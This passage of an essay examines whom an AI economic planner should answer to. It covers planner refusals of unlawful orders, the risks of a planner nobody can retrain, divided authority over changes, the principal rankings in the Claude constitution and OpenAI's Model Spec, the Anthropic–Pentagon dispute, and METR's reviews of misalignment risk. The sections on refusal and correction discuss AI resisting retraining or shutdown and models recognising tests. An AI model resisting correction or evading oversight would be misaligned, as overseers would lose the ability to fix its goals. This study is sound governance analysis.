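Agency loss therefore depends on whose wishes it is measured against. LaCroix says alignment, too, is always relative to some principal, and would ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost" instead of whether it is aligned.

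LaCroix goes further and calls complete alignment with all relevant principals incoherent for sufficiently complex systems, because people value conflicting things. That is true if alignment means giving everyone what they want, but a planner can still follow one coherent social welfare function that some people dislike.

### The officials who can say no

Human officials can refuse an order, leak it to the press or resign. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order that evening. The prosecutor still lost his job, but the refusals showed the public that something was wrong, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

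Orders that need many people are harder to carry out. Suppose an unlawful order needs 50 officials, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 50 obey is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Now suppose 50 copies of one AI model do the work, and the model has a 5% chance of refusing. The copies are likely to decide alike, so the order has about a 95% chance of success. This comparison overstates how independently officials act, since people often obey because their colleagues do, but replacing many people with one model still removes some chances for an order to fail.

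Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes the same loss across a whole society. Rulers and the rich have always depended on other people to work and fight. He argues that Western governments built welfare states after the industrial revolution largely because they feared socialist revolutions. If AI systems and robots could do the work and the fighting, elites would have less reason to pay for schools or accept democratic limits. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case, and it requires capable robots as well as software.

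Officials' power to disobey can harm the public. The Indian health officials who handed out exempt days to absent nurses were also undermining their superiors' orders, and patients suffered. A government that replaced those officials with an obedient AI system would gain more control over how both its good and bad policies were carried out. Whether citizens should welcome that depends on how well they control the government.

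### The case that alignment only relocates the problem

Carvalho asks "who controls those who control the AI". Every AI system gets its goals from somebody, and only a few organizations can build the most capable ones. Those organizations need investors and government permission, so they have interests of their own. Better alignment techniques make a system follow its controllers more exactly, and a system that replaces human staff also removes people who might have objected. The controllers' motives would then matter more than any politician's do now.

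The controllers could avoid this outcome by building a planner that counted everyone equally. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that they won't, because doing so would go against the incentives of every developer with a realistic chance of succeeding. Even developers with a social mission have to raise capital and obey the governments of the countries they work in.

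An AI system's owners can have a very large incentive not to share its gains equally. Suppose the system would create $100 billion a year, and one person in 10,000 is an owner. If a planner shared the gains equally, the owners would get $10 million in total. If they kept a tenth of the gains as profit, they would get $10 billion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore expect an attempt at impartial planning to end in a "tyranny of creator values", which could be disastrous for people who want to live differently.

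Governments might not restrain the owners much. Carvalho expects rich countries to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules on land, energy and data, because they need economic growth to pay for pensions and health care and are competing with China. Governments would then finance the leading companies and protect them from rivals, until companies and security agencies formed what he calls an "AI complex". He admits that this part of his argument weakens if powerful AI is cheap, since more companies could then compete. But cheap AI would not make the elites depend on everyone else again.

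Developers have little incentive to build a fully impartial planner, but that doesn't mean they will build a purely selfish one. Laws, customers and employees push them to give some weight to other people's interests, and companies sometimes accept real costs. Amodei's list of such costs includes delaying the release of a model and putting 5% of the company's stock into a public benefit fund. Calvin's list of complaints includes the company's decision to drop a commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei said the company needed the flexibility. The company made the decisions on both lists without a public vote.

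Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing the single planner with many AI systems, each following norms that the affected people have negotiated. Like Wicksell's voting rule, this does not require anyone in charge to be unusually benevolent. In reply to a related proposal, LaCroix argues that agreement on a fair procedure can reduce disputes over authority but does not solve the problems of imperfect proxies and hidden information.

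### Could the machine refuse its owner?

The relocation argument is strongest against systems that pursue their operators' goals. But a system aligned with everyone's welfare could refuse, as the inspector by the river did, if the factory's owner ordered it to raise output from 4 tonnes to 6. As the last link in the chain, the system would then protect citizens from failures higher up.

Such a system might be a better safeguard than human officials. If a model refused unlawful orders 95% of the time, an order that depended on it would have a 5% chance of success, compared with 8% if it depended on the 50 officials. But the model's owner could reword the order and try again in private. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one of 20 would succeed 64% of the time. In practice, a model that refuses one wording may be more likely to refuse the next, so the attempts would not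 be fully independent.

The owner could also more simply retrain the model until it obeys. If someone can do this, that person's motives matter as much as the relocation argument claims. But if nobody can retrain the model, a mistake in its goals can't be corrected. For example, a planner built in 1800 by people who accepted slavery might have permanently excluded enslaved people from its welfare function.

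Which risk is worse depends on how likely each failure is. Let e be the chance that the planner's goals contain a serious error, a the chance that the people who can retrain it will abuse that power, and f the share of errors that honest controllers would fail to correct. If nobody can retrain the planner, things go badly with probability e. If somebody can, they go badly with probability

a + (1 − a)ef

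Suppose a is 5%, f is 25% and e is 20%. A planner that nobody can correct then fails 20% of the time, compared with just under 10% for a correctable one. Making the planner impossible to retrain is safer only if e is below a / (1 − (1 − a)f), which is 6.6% here. If a, the chance that the controllers abuse their power, is 30% instead, the threshold rises to 36%. The calculation treats an abusive controller and a permanent error as equally bad, but a permanent error may well be worse, since abusive rulers eventually die or lose power.

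### Dividing the authority to change it

A society does not have to choose between one controller and none. It could require several bodies, such as a court, a parliament and an independent agency, to approve any change to the planner's goals. If each body makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, independently of the others, the results are as follows:

| Who must approve a change | Chance that a harmful change passes | Chance that a needed correction passes |
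|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 90% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% |

Requiring two of three bodies to agree is better than relying on one, both for preventing harmful changes and for allowing corrections. Requiring all three nearly eliminates harmful changes but lets any one body block a correction, the obstruction Wicksell feared from a minority veto. The rule could differ by type of change. Any one body might be able to pause the planner, while changing its goals would require two.

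These figures depend on the bodies being independent. If one party appoints the judges and controls the parliament, three approvals may be worth little more than one. The rule also has to bind whoever physically controls the computers. An engineer with access could copy the model and retrain the copy without anyone's approval, unless security measures or colleagues prevented it.

Another answer is to let the planner refuse orders but not resist correction. It would decline to raise the factory's output, explain why, and then let its controllers shut it down or retrain it. A determined owner would still get 6 tonnes eventually, but retraining takes time, leaves records and involves engineers who might refuse or tell someone. This protects citizens only as long as retraining needs people. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic's model Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, so retraining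 may soon need far fewer people.

It would be risky to let the planner resist whenever it was sure it was right. A planner with subtly wrong goals would be just as sure, and people watching would have no easy way to tell the two planners apart.

### How developers rank their principals

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets Claude refuse its principals but not resist them. Claude should give the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (businesses that build products on Claude) and then to users, though the order is not strict. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. Society at large is not in this ranking, although Claude should weigh society's welfare.

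The constitution allows Claude to refuse requests it considers unethical, including requests from Anthropic. It notes that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to refuse to help with such attempts, as a soldier or official might. But Claude must not lie, sabotage its work or try to escape in order to avoid correction. The constitution puts support for human oversight above Claude's other ethical judgements because training may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing. For now, it tells Claude to basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. If Claude refuses to work, its owner can start another model.

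The constitution also gives Anthropic the final say on oversight because current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not because Anthropic claims special wisdom. The question of who the principal is therefore leads back to the legislators and regulators in the first table.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out a similar order, which it calls a chain of command. OpenAI's root rules come first, and no developer or user can override them. OpenAI's other system-level instructions come next, followed by developers' instructions and then users'. Other people's interests enter mainly through the root rules. The document tells models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

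Both companies limit what their customers can make a model do, which protects outsiders from those customers. Neither document gives outsiders comparable power over the company itself. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for removing the benefit of humanity from its models' own objectives, but it didn't need anyone else's consent to do so.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disputed who would have the final say over a model in government hands. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its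 Pentagon case* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

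The government's argument is the retraining problem from a customer's point of view. If the supplier can change a model, the customer has to worry about the supplier's motives. A general would not want a contractor to be able to switch off a weapon during a battle. But if only the government could change the model, citizens would have to rely on the government's motives, and Anthropic's proposed limit on surveillance was meant to protect them from having to do that.

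Each side had some claim to act for the public. Voters elect the president and Congress but not Anthropic's managers, so there is a strong case that the government should decide how to defend the country. But democracies also restrict what elected governments may do to their citizens, and a private company's refusal can help enforce those restrictions. Anthropic could refuse only because the government did not control it. That is some evidence against Carvalho's prediction that companies and the state will merge, although the pressure on Anthropic to give way fits his prediction.

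### What can outsiders confirm?

Citizens also need to know whether a developer's claims about its models are true. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. The company had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). One supporting claim is that hidden, severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely. The report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and it includes a review of the assessment by Claude.

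METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

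This finding gives little reason to trust an AI planner. A system able to run a country's economic policy would be far more capable, so the main reason for reassurance would no longer apply. The finding also bears on whether to build a planner that nobody can retrain. In the earlier example, such a planner was safer only if the chance of a serious error in its goals was below 6.6%, and current methods cannot show with any confidence that the chance is that low.

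The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication or remove any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Evaluators' access has since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their reasoned conclusions.

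The first results came in November and concerned how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a separate question from alignment. METR was willing to disagree with the company that had given it this access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and could disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

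Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), that outsiders need the evidence as well as the verdict. She writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a system would try to escape human control. If evaluators published their evidence, other scientists could judge both the company and the evaluators. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, though some secrecy may be unavoidable.

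Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. The essay points to social ties between METR's staff and employees of AI companies, to METR's small size, and above all to Anthropic's ability to withdraw any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisors away if it dislikes their findings.

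That objection is right about evaluators' authority, but the information they provide still matters. METR cannot dismiss Anthropic's managers or stop a training run, but legislators and regulators can act on what it publishes. For the AI planner in the first table, evaluators would give regulators better information. Someone in the chain would still need both the power to act on a bad report and a reason to do so.

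## Can the planner's goals be chosen fairly?

If the people who control an AI planner have interests of their own, citizens might want a fair procedure for choosing its goals, but somebody has to choose that procedure. If Eva, Finn and Gita vote on the three budgets, Growth wins two to one. If the worst-off person decides, Gita picks Equal. They could vote on which of these rules to use, but Eva and Finn would choose the rule that gives them Growth.

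Adding more votes does not solve this problem, though some procedures give the people who run them much less discretion than others do. It helps to ask who designs the procedure, who can change the result later, and what happens to those who lose.

### Unanimous consent

Wicksell wanted near-unanimous votes on each item of public spending. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock applied the idea to the rules for making later decisions. They thought people could agree unanimously on these rules, even if the rules sometimes let a majority overrule them.

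People can agree on a rule more easily before they know how it will affect them. Suppose Ann and Ben must choose a rule for dividing bread before they know which of them will get more out of each loaf. Each can expect a welfare of 11.2 if the planner maximizes the sum of their welfare, 10.6 if it maximizes the product, and 8.9 if it maximizes the minimum. They might both choose the sum, although a very cautious person would choose the minimum. Once they know who gets more out of each loaf, Ann wants the planner to maximize the minimum and Ben wants it to maximize the sum. An AI system that could tell everyone what they would get under each rule would therefore make agreement harder.

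Unanimity also lets anyone hold out for a better deal. Suppose a plan would benefit all 100 residents of a village, but each has a 1% chance of refusing, perhaps to demand a payment. All 100 will agree only 37% of the time. If 95 votes are enough, the plan passes 99.9% of the time. Buchanan and Tullock weighed the effort of reaching agreement against the harm of being overruled, and looked for the majority that made the total as small as possible. They favoured larger majorities for decisions that could do people more harm, which would surely include the choice of a planner's goals.

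Whoever drafts the proposal has an advantage even if everyone has a veto. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 loaves and will get 30 each if they fail to agree. Whichever of them drafts the proposal can offer the other 31 and keep 69. People who do badly under existing arrangements are also in a weak position to bargain. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament paid the owners £20 million and the enslaved people nothing.

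Changing the goals later would need another unanimous vote, so one person who benefited from a mistake could preserve it.

### Voting on the welfare function

*Social Environment Design Should be Further Developed for AI-based Policy-Making* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people vote on the planner's objective and let the planner find the policies. In each round, people report their preferences, and a voting rule turns the reports into an objective, such as maximizing the sum of everyone's welfare or the welfare of the worst-off person. The planner then sets the rules of the economy, and people respond in their own interest. The next round starts from the resulting state of the economy. In the version in the slides for *Social Environment Design (SED)*, voters choose among the power means of everyone's welfare.

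As an illustration, Zhang and colleagues built a game in which simulated players pick apples. If the players strip an area bare, no apples ever grow there again. The planner taxes the apples in three brackets, shares out the revenue equally, and maximizes

η × (total apples) + (1 − η) × (apples of the worst-off player)

In this simple version, each player has a fixed level of selfishness between 0 and 1, and η is the average of those levels rather than the result of a vote. Setting η this way assumes that selfish players want a larger total, but a selfish player who is bad at picking would do better under a planner that protected the worst-off. The game was published as part of a research agenda, without results.

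If people reported the η they wanted, averaging the reports would reward exaggeration. Suppose three people want 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, so the average is 0.5. The second person can bring it down to 0.4 by claiming to want 0.1. Taking the median would remove this incentive if people's preferences are single-peaked, as they were about the size of the pool. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work whether their planner could get roughly honest reports.

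A bigger difficulty is that people who can foresee the results of each objective will vote for the one whose results they prefer. Eva and Finn know that maximizing the sum leads to Growth, so they vote for the sum, which leaves Gita with 1. The vote on W is then just a vote on the budgets. The vote would be closer to what Buchanan and Tullock had in mind if it covered decades of decisions that nobody could predict.

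The designers also keep much of the power. They draw up the list of objectives, and their model lets the planner's own preferences enter the vote, which could build in a moral standard or a selfish aim such as revenue. Voters can change the objective in the next round, which is an advantage. But the planner maximizes only the current round's objective, so it has no reason to leave apples for the next one. Gita can vote again, but she will keep losing if the others keep voting as they did. Zhang and colleagues note that their framework does not require majority rule, so a different voting rule might protect her.

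### Asking the public

AI companies have held smaller exercises about how chatbots should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. A sample of 1,002 American adults cast 38,252 votes on statements about an AI chatbot's behaviour and contributed 1,127 statements of their own.

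The organizers wanted principles that appealed to people with different outlooks. They used voting patterns to sort the participants into two groups, then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement backed by 95% of one group and 55% of the other scores 0.52, while a statement backed by 75% of both scores 0.56. The second statement ranks higher even if the first group is twice as large, which would give the first statement more supporters overall.

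The organizers trained one model on the public's highest-scoring principles and another on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares protects a minority only if the sorting identifies it as a group. If 3% of the people in each of two groups reject a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement's score falls only from 1 to 0.94.

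The organizers also made many decisions themselves. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, and they wrote 21 opening statements, seven of which came directly from Anthropic's principles. After moderation, 275 statements remained. Moderators removed one statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model could not do, though some citizens might want a planner to do it. Huang and colleagues listed these choices and published the data so that others could criticize the choices.

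OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several contentious requests. A model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. This may overstate how well the Model Spec matched people's views, because the model had already learned about human preferences in training. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

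Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. The company did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. In a follow-up, OpenAI analysed criteria for a good answer, which participants had rated from −10 to 10. Participants could write their own criteria, but nobody else saw them, so one person's idea could not win support from others as it could in Anthropic's experiment.

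OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such exercises as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI. This overstates the participants' role, since they gave advice and the company made the decisions.

Anthropic's staff wrote the current constitution for Claude with feedback from outside reviewers, and Askell and colleagues list several Claude models among its authors. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that a team in San Francisco chose values for a system that operates in dozens of countries, and that such a thorough document makes open questions look settled. Lawfare asks whether outsiders who examine the constitution will ever have real authority to amend it.

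People who dislike the result can switch to another company's chatbot, but they could not switch to another government planner.

### Democratic control

Kasy argues that the people affected by automated decisions should control the objectives, as well as the data and computers needed to pursue them. He expects private companies to maximize profit, so well-meaning managers can do little unless strikes, boycotts, lawsuits or regulation change what is profitable.

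He argues that individual consent is not enough. Suppose a health insurer offers each patient $10 for their records, learns which traits predict a disease, and charges people with those traits $500 more. One person's records hardly affect what the insurer learns, so a high-risk patient who refuses to sell still pays the extra $500 and misses out on the $10. Everyone therefore sells, and the high-risk patients end up $490 worse off. They would reject the whole scheme if it were put to a vote, so Wicksell's rule would protect them.

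Kasy also describes how to find out whose interests a government serves by working out what welfare weights would justify its decisions. Suppose an AI planner rejects a tax that would cost Ivan a dollar and give Hana 50 cents. It must value a dollar for Hana at no more than twice a dollar for Ivan. If it had promised to maximize the sum of logarithms, it should have valued her dollar at five times his, so citizens would have evidence that it was pursuing some other goal.

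A public body that controlled the data and computers would have interests too. Kasy proposes sharing control widely, at many levels of society. That would make it harder for one group to take over, but somebody would still have to decide who counts as affected by a decision and which level prevails when two disagree. Arrow's theorem also rules out an ideal way to combine people's rankings of the options. People on the losing side of a decision at least keep the right to campaign and try again.

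### What people would want if they knew more

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004. Under this proposal, a powerful AI system would work out what people would want if they were wiser and more like the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agreed. This resembles requiring unanimous consent, except that people don't vote, so nobody could withhold a vote until they were paid.

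The programmers would still have to define what counts as an improvement on a person's present wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's values change for reasons other than learning facts. Suppose Gita would come to love opera if she spent a year going to it, and football if she spent the year at matches. Neither year would leave her better informed than the other, so an AI system would have no obvious way to decide which of her future preferences to follow.

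The planner could also be hard to correct. If residents protested, it could answer that they would agree if they understood more. That might be true, but a planner that had extrapolated their wishes badly would give the same answer.

Goldstein and Salib discuss a similar idea, in which a superintelligent AI does millions of years' worth of human reflection in an hour. If its conclusions differed greatly from what people believe, society could force everyone to obey them, or it could let the AI argue for them in public with no special power to impose them. They call the second option the liberal one, though they suspect that the AI might struggle to convince people. The second option lets people reject a bad extrapolation, but it also delays a good one.

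### Negotiated rules for many AIs

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a system of many AIs to a single planner. Each AI would follow negotiated standards that depend on its job. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, and personal assistants would serve their users without harming others. The standards need not follow majority preference. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduced copyrighted stories, but the rules could give the copyright holders a veto.

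They think people will find it much easier to agree on such standards than on a way of ranking every possible state of the world. Where an AI system hardly affects outsiders, its owner can run it without anyone else's agreement. They suggest that if talks fail on something more serious, we use norms that people would agree to. Someone then has to work out what those norms are, as with extrapolated volition.

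The result of a negotiation also depends on where the parties start. Suppose the factory's owner and his neighbours agree on 4 tonnes a day and split the gains equally. If the owner has the right to pollute until they agree, he ends up with $38 a day and the neighbours lose $22. If the neighbours have the right to clean water until they agree, each side ends up with $8 a day. Output is 4 tonnes either way, but the starting rights are worth $30 a day to the owner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a fair agreement may need a fair starting point, and a legislature or court would have to provide it.

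### Elections and copied voters

Goldstein and Salib's case for democracy requires voters to notice when things are going badly and remove the government, but not to know which policy is best. The losers accept the result because they expect another chance to win. Suppose 30% of new governments are bad, and at each election voters remove a bad government 60% of the time and a good one 20% of the time. In the long run, bad governments would hold office 12.5% of the time. A permanent planner chosen from the same pool would have a 30% chance of being bad.

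Elections also affect what rulers spend money on. A ruler with $1 million who needs ten supporters can pay them $100,000 each. One who needs 100,000 supporters can pay them only $10 each, so spending it on a water system worth $30 to each of them is a better way to win their votes. Goldstein and Salib use this argument to answer fears that AI will make ordinary people powerless. If one company owned all the AI labour, they argue, voters would find it easy to tax or even expropriate it. That assumes elections would still decide who governs, which might not be true in Carvalho's worst case.

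They also value democracy as a way for people with different values to compromise, since voters can bargain through their representatives and rights protect minorities from losing everything. They expect such compromise to matter more in a future with many kinds of minds, which could disagree about more things than humans do.

Letting AI systems vote would be a problem because people could copy them. If a proposal were losing by 5,500 votes to 4,500, its backers could win by adding 1,001 copies of an AI that agrees with them. At $20 each, the copies would cost about $20,000.

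Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI systems serving a particular person might have no vote, since they would only duplicate that person's. For systems with preferences of their own, the law could limit copying, require random variation in the copies' political views, or cap the AI share of the vote. AI systems would still have influence under a cap. If they cast 10% of the votes and all backed one candidate, that candidate would need only about 45% of the human vote to win.

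The law could also require every new AI to hold basic liberal values, but somebody would have to decide what those values are. Goldstein and Salib think the constitution should protect many of these rules from ordinary majorities. Following Buchanan and Tullock, they expect all sides to prefer such rules, because a contest to manufacture voters would be expensive and could destroy the democracy they were competing to control.

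### Rulers whom nobody can understand

In the example of good and bad governments, elections help only because voters dismiss bad governments more often than good ones. If voters could not tell the two apart, bad governments would again hold office 30% of the time. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government have always taken this ability for granted, because they assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

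Legislators can hold a central bank to account even though its staff know more economics. They can check whether it has met its inflation target, question its managers and replace them. Even if the managers explain themselves badly, legislators can still question and replace them. If three such checks each miss an abuse 20% of the time and fail independently, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. Rost argues that with a superintelligent planner the checks would fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its work. In the extreme case, where they always fail together, all three would miss the abuse 20% of the time.

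Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, is an example of hidden reasoning. It is a simple statistical model, but its developer kept the details secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult it, with warnings about its limits, but would not let it determine sentences. Judges could consult it without letting it decide because they could form their own opinion of a case. Better tools for inspecting AI systems may reveal hidden reasoning, but they would not help with reasoning beyond human understanding.

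Limits on the planner's powers might not last either. If the planner did one job very well, legislatures would have good reason to give it another, and each step could be democratic. In a crisis, it might act outside its mandate, and people would probably approve afterwards if it succeeded.

One objection is that Rost's conclusion follows from the definitions. Tests drawn from democratic theory check whether people can understand and challenge their rulers, so a ruler defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail. Rost replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions, and that the failure reveals an assumption nobody had needed to state. That reply works for a radically superior planner, but it applies less to one whose plans people could check, even if they could not have devised them.

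### Would a good enough planner need checks?

Supporters of AI planning can point out that human government fails many of the same tests. According to the slides for *Social Environment Design (SED)*, American policymakers often put re-election or lobbyists ahead of the public and cannot predict what their policies will do. On some theories, a government is legitimate to the extent that it produces just outcomes, so a planner that reliably produced more just outcomes would have the stronger claim to rule. Rost calls this the strongest case for AI government.

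Berdoz and Wattenhofer cite a result that could support the same view. Under standard conditions, once society has settled on W, any other consideration, including the planner's own opinions, can only break ties between equally good outcomes. If a planner maximized W, a court or parliament that blocked its decisions would usually make things worse by society's own standard.

Checks also take time. Suppose a new health policy would save 1,000 lives a year and reviewing it takes a year. A review that could catch an error that would kill 100,000 people is worth the delay only if the chance of such an error is above 1%. If the planner were reliable enough that the chance was below 1%, the review would be expected to lose more lives than it saved.

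It is hard to know whether the chance is below 1%. Reviews are one of the main ways to collect the evidence, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk from its current models. Rost adds that a superior planner could influence the statistics people use to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those statistics still measure what they care about.

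In an example from Goldstein and Salib, a small group with good values could try to seize power and would achieve 50% of the best possible future if it succeeded, while liberal institutions would certainly achieve 45%. The takeover would need more than a 90% chance of success to be the better bet, but in their example it has only a 20% chance. If liberal institutions achieved only 15%, a chance above 30% would be enough. People who think existing governments are very bad will therefore accept a much less reliable planner.

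Supporters could ask for a more modest planner, limited to jobs whose results people can judge for themselves. Rost suggests a similar restriction. Residents can tell whether the buses run on time without understanding how the planner wrote the timetable. But they cannot check in the same way whether the planner gave enough weight to the village that lost its bus, because that depends on which W they think it should follow.
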